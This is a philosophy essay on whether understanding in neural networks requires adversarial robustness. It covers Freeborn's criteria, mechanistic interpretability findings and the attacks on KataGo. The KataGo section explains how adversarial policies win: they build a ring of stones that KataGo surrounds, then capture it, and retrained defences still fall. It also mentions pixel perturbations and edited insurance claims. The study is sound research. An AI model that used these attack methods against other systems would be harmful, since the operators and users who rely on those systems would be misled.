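Hills, Grimm and Strevens wrote about people, so their accounts need some adapting to apply to a neural network. A few philosophers have recently written accounts specifically for AI systems. They can use evidence that we rarely have about people, because researchers can read every number inside a network, change some of them and see how the output changes. None of their definitions mentions an adversary, but one account includes a test that at first looks like a demand for worst-case robustness.

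### Freeborn's four criteria

Freeborn calls his notion "systematic understanding" and deliberately keeps it undemanding, so that a machine could have it. What the agent understands is a particular property of some system, for example the shape of Mars's orbit or which animal is in a picture. It understands the property insofar as it meets four criteria:

- It contains an adequate model of some part of the system.
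- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the system. For an image classifier, these include the steps that turn a scene into numbers and the rule that the label with the highest score is the answer.
- The agent can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the agent's purposes, so the model may leave things out or distort them.

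Freeborn treats memorising as the extreme case in which there is no understanding at all. He makes this precise by asking how much storage a description of the data takes up. Let $L(D)$ be the length of the data written out in full, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis about them, and $L(D\mid H)$ the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D)$$

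Suppose the data are sums in which the numbers wrap around after 112, so that 110 + 5 gives 2 instead of 115. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. The sentence "Add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes about 500 bits as plain text and is enough to work out every answer in the table.

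A short description isn't enough for understanding. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them has also found a pattern in its training pictures, but it has learned nothing about cows from that pattern.

### The stability test

To find out whether a system has only memorised its examples, Freeborn suggests changing things that shouldn't affect the answer. Let $\widehat{p}(S,\omega)$ be the answer that system $S$ gives in situation $\omega$, and let $\Pi$ be a family of "structure-preserving" changes $\pi$. The test is whether

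$$\widehat{p}(S,\omega)\approx\widehat{p}(S,\pi(\omega))\quad\text{for all }\omega\text{ in the intended domain and all }\pi\in\Pi$$

The answer should stay about the same in every situation and under every change in the family $\Pi$. Freeborn calls this kind of stability a necessary condition for not memorising. So if one change in $\Pi$ turns "dog" into "ostrich" on one photograph, a strict reader would conclude that the classifier has memorised its pictures and doesn't understand them.

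Small adversarial changes seem to belong to Freeborn's family of changes, which should vary what is irrelevant to the property and preserve whatever determines it. His examples for pictures are changes in background and lighting. Altering a few pixels in a picture of a spaniel seems to fit too, since the animal is still a spaniel. Freeborn's explanation of the formula also covers changes to how a situation is presented, which includes tampering with pixels. Without that explanation, the formula could be read as covering only changes to the scene, such as a sticker on a road sign, whereas an attacker usually alters the pixels after the camera has taken the picture.

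The strict reading is still wrong, because Freeborn introduces the formula as requiring only "some degree of stability". Suppose an attacker could make a million small changes to a photograph, and ten of them would produce a wrong label. The classifier fails a worst-case test, but its answer survives 99.999% of the changes, which is a high degree of stability by ordinary standards. Freeborn adds that a system understands more when its answers remain stable across a wider family of changes. A successful attack shows that this family is narrower than we might have hoped, so on his account the classifier has less understanding than we thought, but it may still have some.

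The strict reading also defeats the purpose of the test, which is to detect memorising. The network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got most ordinary pictures right but none under attack. If the ordinary pictures were not in its training data, as is standard in such tests, it could not have got them right by looking them up in a stored table of training pictures. The attacks therefore reveal a weakness in this network other than memorising.

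Stability also does not guarantee that the answers are right. A program that labels every picture "dog" passes the stability test, and only the other criteria rule it out.

Freeborn says in a note that what counts as structure-preserving is "necessarily interest-relative" and that the bridge principles must specify it. As on Søndergaard's account, stickers on road signs would then matter for driverless cars but not for holiday photographs. Freeborn counts bridge principles as part of the system only if they are fixed when people start using it, which seems to prevent a company from looking at the results and then dropping every change that its classifier failed on. The company could still choose a narrow set of changes beforehand, but its claim to have built something that understands would then be equally narrow.

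On Freeborn's account, a defence outside the network can also add to the system's understanding, because bridge principles can be part of the system. Suppose engineers add a step that smooths every picture before the network receives it, which removes an attacker's changes. The network's weights stay the same, but the whole program now gives stable answers across a wider family of changes.

### A network that learned to add

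Freeborn's clearest example is a network that learns the wrap-around sums. He trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on a random 60% of the 12,769 sums and tested it on the other 5,100 or so. It soon got nearly all the training sums right but did badly on the others until, after much more training, its accuracy on them rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking".

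In this task, we know exactly which changes to the numbers preserve the answer. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second doesn't affect the result, so 110 + 5 and 111 + 4 both give 2. A stored table that contains only the first sum would not help the network with the second. Freeborn also broke down the network's scores for the possible answers into waves of different frequencies. A few frequencies stood out, as we would expect if the network used a rule that depends only on the total. If it had memorised the answers, the scores would probably have been spread over many more frequencies.

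We could test this network on all 12,769 sums, so, unlike with photographs, we could prove worst-case robustness. Freeborn doesn't require it. He reports nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen sums and calls this an especially clear case of understanding. If the network got 99.9% of them right, an opponent who knew the remaining five or so could make it fail every time. It would be strange to conclude that the network hadn't learned the rule.

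### Local fracturing

Freeborn thinks most networks achieve only what he calls "fractured understanding". They learn real patterns, but as a patchwork that works in some cases and not others. Training encourages this, because once a patchwork gives good enough answers, there is little pressure to replace it with something more unified. In the addition example, that pressure came from a penalty on large weights, and without it such networks keep memorising.

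One kind of fracturing, which he calls "local fracturing", comes close to describing an adversarial failure. Many networks are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. The effect is to divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Here is an invented example with a single input $x$ and one such unit:

$$s(x)=x-20\max(0,\,x-1)$$

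Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". At $x=0.9$ the second term is zero, so the score is 0.9 and the answer is "cat". At $x=1.1$ the second term is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the score is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 and the answer is "dog". The formula changes at $x=1$, and a small step across that boundary reverses the answer. If the formula used below $x=1$ applied everywhere, the score at $x=1.1$ would be 1.1 and the answer would still be "cat".

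Freeborn thinks a network with such failures can still have partial understanding, because it can follow a real pattern on one side of the boundary but not on the other.

A patchwork also limits what we can learn from a single failure. Freeborn borrows a distinction from Votsis, who says that evidence for one part of a unified theory supports the other parts, while evidence for one claim in a mere collection doesn't support the rest. The same should be true of evidence *against* a part. If a classifier recognizes spaniels on lawns and spaniels on sofas by separate means, neither a successful attack on a lawn picture nor a correct answer on one is much evidence about how it handles sofa pictures.

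Local fracturing can't explain every adversarial failure. The toy classifier with 10,000 inputs applies one linear formula everywhere, so it has no such boundaries, but an opponent can still make it misclassify a cat as a dog. Deep networks may be different, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found non-linear behaviour in them that fits Freeborn's description better.

### Three tiers of understanding

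In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (preprint 2025, journal version 2026), Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to see how things are connected. They ask what researchers have found inside language models that could amount to this, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which builds on the one below.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity, or "feature", that appears when a text in any of several languages mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and when a picture shows it. When they raised this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what it looked like, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Such features therefore affect what the model does.

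*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, but researchers could read the state of nearly every square from its internal activity. When they altered its internal record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule, as in the wrap-around sums. One network that researchers analyzed placed the numbers on a circle and added them as angles, so that 55 + 71 goes once around to 13. It scored each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from that point, which gives 13 a score of 1 and 12 a score of 0.9985. The network separated such close scores by repeating the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds. With just two circles, one turning 20 times as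 fast as the other, 12 would score only 0.44 on the fast circle, and 13's lead over the next-highest answer in the combined score would grow from 0.0015 to 0.13.

How an adversarial failure would limit a model's understanding depends on the tier. On the first tier, if an altered photograph of a spaniel doesn't activate a model's "dog" feature, the model's concept of a dog connects fewer of the ways a dog can appear, but the model may still have the concept. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a feature can have the function of representing dogs. If it does, activating it for something else is a mistake, and a feature can misrepresent dogs only if it represents them. On the second tier, an attack that gave Othello-GPT a false record of one square would make it wrong about one fact in that game, but wouldn't remove its general grasp of how moves change the board. A failure on the third tier would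 be most serious if it showed that the model had never used a rule.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe how networks store more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. This overlap may help explain why the first tier is vulnerable. If two features lie 88 degrees apart, activating one at strength 1 also activates the other at cos 88° ≈ 0.035, which usually has little effect. But if an attacker activates 200 features at strength 1, and each overlaps with "ostrich" by this much, their combined effect on "ostrich" is 200 × 0.035 = 7. Gorton and Lewis trace adversarial examples to this kind of overlap.

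### Sound circuitry that doesn't control the answer

Even a model that has learned a rule doesn't always use it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models usually apply several mechanisms to the same question at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the total at around 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. Neither could find the answer alone, but together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann therefore dislike Freeborn's word "fractured", which suggests that the model was once unified. In their view, combining several mechanisms doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

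They use the term "sound circuitry" for any combination of parts that reflects the structure relevant to the task and would give reliably correct answers if it were in charge. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if that case correctly activates some sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. A model can therefore contain sound circuitry and still fail, because the circuitry may be:

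- *dormant*, if the case doesn't activate it
- *misapplied*, if it is active but works on the wrong information, as when a model of taxi routes loses its place on an accurate internal map of Manhattan
- *outvoted*, if other mechanisms have more influence on the answer
- *short of computation*, if the model must answer at once and has no room for intermediate steps

Researchers have found a circuit in a model that correctly evaluates the form of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Other mechanisms in the model respond to whether the content is plausible, and they often override the circuit when the premises are absurd. For example, the model is more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. All apples are fruits." than "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." Both conclusions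 follow from their premises, though the second also requires that there are apples.

If an opponent chose absurd terms to make the model reject a valid argument, the input would be adversarial, because validity doesn't depend on the terms. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the model would not understand what it was doing in that case. But it could still understand syllogisms in general, because the circuit that evaluates their form would be intact and might control the answer in other cases. They also cite a study of models that kept making mistakes when matching brackets. When researchers strengthened the models' more reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

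### Depth, hold and scope

When we say that a model understands a whole domain, Queloz and Beckmann want us to specify the *scope* of the claim, meaning the cases and conditions of use it covers. Within that scope, the model's understanding has a *depth*, which depends on how accurate and general its sound circuitry is, and a *hold*, which depends on how reliably that circuitry is correctly activated and in control.

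Suppose an opponent gives two models the same 100 syllogisms, and both score 60%. The first has a circuit that can judge all 100 correctly, but other mechanisms override it 40 times and produce a wrong answer. The second has a circuit that is never overridden but can judge only 60 correctly. The first model has the deeper understanding but applies it less reliably. Engineers can't tell the two apart from their scores, but they need to, because they might be able to help the first by changing the balance between mechanisms it already has, whereas the second has to learn more logic.

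An attack that outweighs sound circuitry therefore reduces hold but not depth. If our claim about the model doesn't cover attacks, the attack reduces neither.

In the toy classifier, by contrast, the attack works through the same weights that usually give the right answer. Queloz and Beckmann say that circuitry is sound only relative to a task and a range of cases, so its weights may be sound for ordinary pictures but unsound for a range that includes attacks. If so, on their account, the attack counts against the depth of the classifier's understanding over the wider range.

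Having several mechanisms for the same task may not protect a model from attack. When researchers disabled a part of GPT-2 Small that helps it work out which of two people received a drink, other parts took over its job. This shows that the model can still do the task after internal damage. An opponent who alters the question, however, leaves all the mechanisms in place and may mislead several of them at once, because they all depend on the same words.

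### Indicators of understanding

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) define understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and can be used to predict and compress data about it. Their definition doesn't include robustness, but they think we have the concept of understanding because it helps us find people whose competence is robust enough to trust. They treat success on hard new cases and correct answers to "what if" questions as signs of understanding, and brittle performance as evidence against it. Most people who use AI systems have to rely on behavioral evidence like this because they can't inspect the systems' circuitry.

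Another sign on their list is "patterned error". Someone who understands a subject still makes mistakes, but they reflect the limits of her model of it, whereas someone without understanding fails erratically. The student who misread the smudged label and gave the correct stretch for the wrong weight made a patterned error. The sign is harder to apply to targeted attacks. AlexNet's "ostrich" answers form a pattern, but Szegedy and colleagues picked the label, so we would learn more about AlexNet's own model of animals from mistakes that nobody chose for it.

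Tamir and Shech (2023), in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, likewise propose factors that indicate understanding but do not strictly define it. These are robust and reliable performance, relevant information inside the system, and a well-structured internal representation. A successful adversarial attack therefore weakens one of the indicators, but it need not weaken the other two. As Freeborn observes, such indicators can be present without one another in different systems and tasks.

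In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt (2024) assess understanding entirely by behaviour. They propose three levels of questions, which ask for information, for an explanation, and for what would happen in different circumstances. In the spring example, we could ask what Hooke's law is, why a 10 N weight stretches the spring by 5 cm, and how far the same weight would stretch the spring if we cut it in half.

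If an adversary reworded the last question on such a benchmark so that a model answered 10 cm instead of 2.5 cm, the model would lose a mark for counterfactual inference, even if it had only misread the question. The benchmark's writers also have to decide whether to include such rewordings. Queloz and Beckmann object in their paper on polyphony that a model could score 95% on a benchmark by relying heavily on shortcuts. A low score under attack is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which part of the model went wrong.

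### What critics object

Some critics deny that circuitry inside a network could ever amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this objection that they credit to a reviewer. A suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. According to the objection, the fact that researchers can find the state of the board in Othello-GPT is likewise no reason to say that it understands the state of the board.

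Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. Researchers can read the squares with a linear formula if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. The directions that represent neighbouring squares also lie close together. Finally, changing the model's internal record of the board changes its moves.

The last reply is the most important for showing that the model uses the record, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Changing a jet stream inside a climate model would also change its forecast. *Why We Care About Understanding* seems to accept this consequence, because it places many large climate models and many neural networks in a category it calls "opaque understanding". A critic who finds that absurd won't be persuaded by robustness either, and won't see an adversarial failure as a loss of understanding, because they think the model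 had none to begin with.

Other critics say that language models only combine stored heuristics or program templates. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a stored procedure can embody a grasp of a rule, as in the addition example. They treat discovering a new rule while solving a problem as a separate ability. An adversary could test the ability to discover rules with a puzzle based on an unfamiliar rule, but not by altering a few pixels in a picture of a dog.

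Mancoridis and colleagues, a third group of critics, argue from failures much as Goodfellow and colleagues did, and also use the comparison to a Potemkin village. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding". Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind the façade, since the model could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake. The circuitry needed to write the poem might have been missing, dormant, misapplied or overridden, and we can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

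A defender of the model could use this kind of reply to excuse any failure, saying after every successful attack that sound circuitry was present but something kept it from affecting the output. The claim is convincing for syllogisms because researchers found the circuit and saw other mechanisms override it. Nobody in this exchange offers comparable evidence for the rhyme, so the defender has only pointed out a possibility.

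Such evidence is hardest to get for the largest models. Queloz and Beckmann concede that their examples come from relatively small models and that nobody can fully analyze how a leading model works. They think it is often enough to investigate how a model performs one type of task. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack rates on commercial models measure only the models' answers. Finding out whether those attacks exposed a shallow understanding of the pictures or a weak hold would require examining the models' internals during the attacks.

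## What is the best case for making adversarial robustness a condition?

None of the accounts so far requires success against every opponent. One direct argument for such a requirement would build on Grimm's remark that grasping a cause includes seeing which changes would "fail to lead" to a change in the effect.

### Mistaking an irrelevant change for a relevant one

Michael Strevens's 2008 book *Depth* contains a test for what makes a difference to an event. You start with a description of the causes that is full enough to guarantee the event. You then delete everything you can without losing the guarantee, and replace exact details with vaguer ones wherever those are enough. The test counts only what remains as having made a difference.

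Suppose the cup in Grimm's café tips over whenever a force of more than 2 newtons pushes it, and the knock pushed it with 3.2 newtons. A full description might mention the coffee in the cup, the knock, its exact force, the colour of the tablecloth and the pull of the Moon. The spill still follows if we delete the tablecloth and the Moon and replace "3.2 newtons" with "more than 2 newtons", but not if we delete the knock.

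Someone who thinks the tablecloth's colour helped to spill the coffee has included something irrelevant in the explanation. A defender of a robustness condition can say that a classifier makes the same mistake when a slight change to some pixels turns its answer from "dog" to "ostrich". The change has no bearing on which animal is pictured, but the classifier treats it as if it did. If understanding requires telling what matters from what doesn't, a system that an irrelevant change can fool seems to lack understanding.

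Something can change an answer without being treated as relevant. The smudge on the label changed the student's answer about the spring, but she didn't think that smudges stretch springs. A defender could reply that a simple classifier only assigns labels, so changes in those labels are our only evidence of what it treats as relevant. That is fair, but then we also have to count the cases where the label doesn't change. Of all the ways to move each of the toy classifier's inputs up or down by 0.06, only a vanishingly small share turn "cat" into "dog", and for all the others the label correctly stays the same.

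Strevens's test doesn't require perfection either. The explanation it produces leaves out whatever made no difference, so a person can grasp it without having a correct opinion about every irrelevant thing. Grasp also comes in degrees. Strevens thinks even the biology student who applies formulas for the effective population by rote grasps that property a little, and more than people who have never heard of it.

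The argument is more damaging when a system repeatedly relies on the same irrelevant factor. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but it was using actors' names, some of which were associated with positive reviews in the data and others with negative ones. When the researchers replaced a name with one of the opposite kind, the model's verdict often reversed. An actor's name doesn't settle whether a reviewer liked the film, so the model was wrong about what a review's verdict depends on. But discovering this error doesn't require an opponent, because swapping names at random would also reveal it, and testing the model on reviews of next year's films might too.

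So the irrelevance argument supports only a weak general condition, that a system must ignore most, but not necessarily all, of what is irrelevant to its subject. By the same argument, robustness above that minimum is a matter of degree, because each kind of irrelevant change that fools a system counts somewhat against its understanding.

### Subjects that contain opponents

Unlike spaniels, fraud changes in response to the program that labels it. Suppose a bank's program flags every transfer above 10,000 euros and catches 95% of fraud in its first month. Thieves notice and start sending 9,900 euros at a time. The program now catches very little, although it hasn't changed. In a domain like this, a rare failure becomes common because people have a reason to look for it and exploit it repeatedly.

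Understanding fraud also includes understanding how thieves respond. Someone who knows last month's tricks but has no idea how thieves would react to a new limit is missing a dependence relation. The same is true of a lawyer who drafts a contract without seeing how the other side could twist it. In these domains, existing accounts of understanding already require some success on hostile inputs, so we don't need to add a robustness condition.

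Only some attacks on a fraud detector are part of the subject of fraud. An expert on fraud should expect a thief to split a large payment into small ones. But a thief who breaks into the bank's network and alters the numbers that reach the program is tampering with its input, much like someone who alters the pixels of a photograph. The game of Go is a good test case because an opponent can attack a program without tampering with its input.

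### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and a player captures a group by filling all of them. KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to look ahead from the promising moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

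Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

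Their first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while the attacker's stray stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, that territory didn't count, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing so early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

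They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and it exposed a more serious weakness. When the repaired KataGo played without search, the attacker won all 1,048 games. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

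The second attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker is otherwise bad at Go. Tony Wang, a Go novice on the team, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games* on the project's website. People can also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, beat KataGo in 2022, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat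 practically anyone.

Other programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used rings to beat these and several other programs.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attack of this kind was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game against the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against one of those networks at 4,096 visits.

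*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later KataGo networks and tests of two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can compare distant points on the board directly. KataGo's own network is convolutional, so information spreads mainly from each point to its neighbours. The table gives the results of ring attacks from both teams, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

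| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
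| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that no defence stopped ring attacks. It doesn't show whether KataGo became safer over time, because the attackers differ from row to row. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

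The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of its games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites KataGo as a state-of-the-art program that adversarial strategies can exploit. KataGo has since become stronger. Its website announced new networks in March and April 2026, but the announcements don't mention rings, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the deciding game was mainly a contest over territory without fierce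 fighting, which doesn't sound like a ring attack. The match is evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength and doesn't show whether the weakness remains.

### Did KataGo lack a concept?

Tseng and colleagues think leading Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to handle. To judge whether a group is in danger, a network needs some way to count the group's liberties. In comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network might have learned to do this with a running total. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the count from the neighbour on one side, then pass the total to the neighbour on the other side.

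This works for a line of stones, because the count starts at one end and stops at the other, but a ring has no ends. If a ring of 20 stones has 3 liberties and the count moves one stone per step, the count reaches 3 after one trip around and 6 after two, so the ring looks twice as safe as it is. A network could avoid the mistake by keeping track of which points it has counted, but that is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training offers little reward for learning it.

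Wu supports this explanation by observing that KataGo's misjudgement disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring, even when the inner group remains surrounded. But Wu was only somewhat more than 70% confident in the explanation, and that was before Tseng and colleagues beat a program built on a vision transformer. Their result counts against the idea that convolutional networks are to blame, but leaves open whether rings are too rare in training. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore unusual positions.

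If Wu is roughly right, KataGo's concept of a group's safety agreed with ours for almost every group except large rings. This would be a real gap in its understanding of Go, and a different kind of failure from mislabelling an altered photograph. Every stone was in plain view, and the ring really was in danger. The attack therefore shows that KataGo misjudged a whole class of positions, rather than that it was sensitive to how a position was presented. Another attack from 2022, which Wang and colleagues discuss, is more like altering pixels. It added two moves that hardly changed who was likely to win but made KataGo play badly when it searched little.

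KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones existed before anyone exploited it. Somebody who set up a hundred such rings at random would have found it without an opponent. Programmers already knew that ELF OpenGo, another Go program, often mishandled "ladders", a common pattern that beginners learn. An automated opponent was useful because nobody had thought to test rings, although Go players had been using KataGo since 2019.

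Later training seems to have only partly filled the gap. The attackers that beat the retrained networks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, in ways that make little difference to how hard it is for a person to respond. A network with a general concept of a ring should have coped with these variations too, so the retrained networks had probably learned to handle only particular kinds of ring.

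Still, we shouldn't conclude that KataGo doesn't understand Go. It eventually detects the threat to its ring, though too late, and it evaluates such positions more accurately when it searches more. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and we could describe their understanding the same way.

### How much opposition must a Go player withstand?

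Go is a contest, so a player who can't handle hostile moves at all doesn't understand it. But a strict worst-case condition would require a strategy that no opponent could exploit, and nobody knows how to compute perfect play in a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

Tseng and colleagues use more modest standards. Under one, a program is robust if nobody can make it lose through a blunder that a human wouldn't commit. Under another, a program is more robust the more computation someone needs to train a successful attacker. Someone who thinks understanding requires robustness could adopt the first standard as a condition on understanding Go. It is still a worst-case condition, since one exploitable blunder violates it, but mistakes that people also make don't count against the program.

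Adversarial robustness might be a reasonable condition on *fully* understanding Go. But if it were required for any understanding of Go, KataGo would count as having none, just like a program that places stones at random.

A defender might prefer to count losses among the opponents KataGo actually meets. Suppose it wins every ordinary game at 4,096 visits and loses 97.3% of games against players who build rings. If one opponent in a thousand builds rings, it loses about 0.1% of its games, and if one in ten does, it loses about 10%. Once the trick is public and there is prize money, every opponent has a reason to use it, and the losses could approach 97%. But although KataGo became less reliable against opponents who had read the paper by Wang and colleagues, its grasp of Go did not collapse when the paper was published.

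The argument from opponents therefore establishes robustness as a condition for understanding in some domains only. If hostile moves are part of a subject, a system must cope with many of them to understand it, and the more it copes with, the more it understands. This doesn't apply to naming animals in photographs, because an attacker's changes to the pixels are not part of the subject.

### Relying on a system under attack

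The loss of reliability suggests another argument, because we ask whether something understands partly to decide whether to trust it. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from an AI model. Before she acts on it, she has to decide whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only repeating medical language. They argue that she can't escape this question by avoiding the word "understanding". If she asks whether the model's pattern-matching follows the structure of the disease, she is drawing much the same distinction.

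A defender of the robustness condition can build on this. Suppose an insurer uses the same model and some claimants edit their medical notes to get more money. If small edits can fool the model, the insurer shouldn't rely on it. And if we attribute understanding to show people what they can rely on, it seems we shouldn't say the model understands the disease.

The insurer's problem is real, but it concerns the scope of the claim that the model understands. For Queloz and Beckmann, such a claim gives us a provisional reason to trust the model's answers within that scope. The doctor can be right that the model understands the disease when the notes are written honestly, and the insurer can be right that the same model doesn't when claimants may have edited them.

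In an experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name this disease, but a feature for it was active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This result gives the doctor some reason to trust the model on similar cases, but the insurer would also have to test it on edited notes.

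Whether we can rely on a model depends on the conditions it will face, even when nobody is attacking it. The taxi model that Queloz and Beckmann discuss has an accurate internal map of Manhattan and chose legal turns nearly all the time. It did much worse when researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. A company could reasonably rely on the model to plan ordinary trips, but not in a city where pranksters kept blocking streets, even though its internal map would be just as accurate.

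We may need a system to be robust before we can trust it under attack, but that doesn't show that it needs robustness in order to understand. A defender might object that if the purpose of the concept of understanding is to guide trust, perhaps anything we need for trust is part of the concept. But a bribed accountant may understand a company's books perfectly, and we still shouldn't trust what she tells us about them. We can also trust a kitchen thermometer, which doesn't understand anything.

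A bigger worry is that people forget a claim's scope. If an engineer tells the insurer that the model "understands preeclampsia" without mentioning edited notes, the insurer may lose a lot of money. So the engineer should state the scope and, where attacks are likely, test the model under attack before making the claim. But this is a rule about what to tell people, and it leaves open what understanding is.

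The argument from trust thus supports requiring robustness only for claims about settings where people expect attackers. Such a claim also has to specify what kind of attack it covers and how the system will run. The nine-round version of KataGo lost 81% of its games to one attacker at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, so the claim that it can cope with that attacker is false at the lower number of visits and close to true at the higher one.

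## Would the condition deny understanding to people?

One of the standards that Tseng and colleagues use for Go programs excuses blunders that a human would also commit. Without some such exemption, a strict worst-case condition would apply to people too, and people also fail on inputs that someone has designed to make them fail. The argument by parity turns this against the condition:

1. People understand many things.
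2. For many of the things they understand, someone can design inputs on which they fail.
3. Therefore understanding something does not require success on every input designed to cause failure.

Someone could keep the strict condition by denying 1 and saying that people understand hardly anything, but the condition would then no longer separate neural networks from people. It is harder to say whether 2 is true in the sense the argument needs. For that, the trick must leave the correct answer unchanged or obvious, and the people who fall for it must otherwise understand the subject.

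### Altered pictures

The small changes that fool image classifiers usually look like harmless noise to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they affect people anyway. The researchers altered photographs to make ten networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. The changes were large enough to notice, at 32 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random pattern, and 38 people chose between the two labels. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which hardly affected networks.

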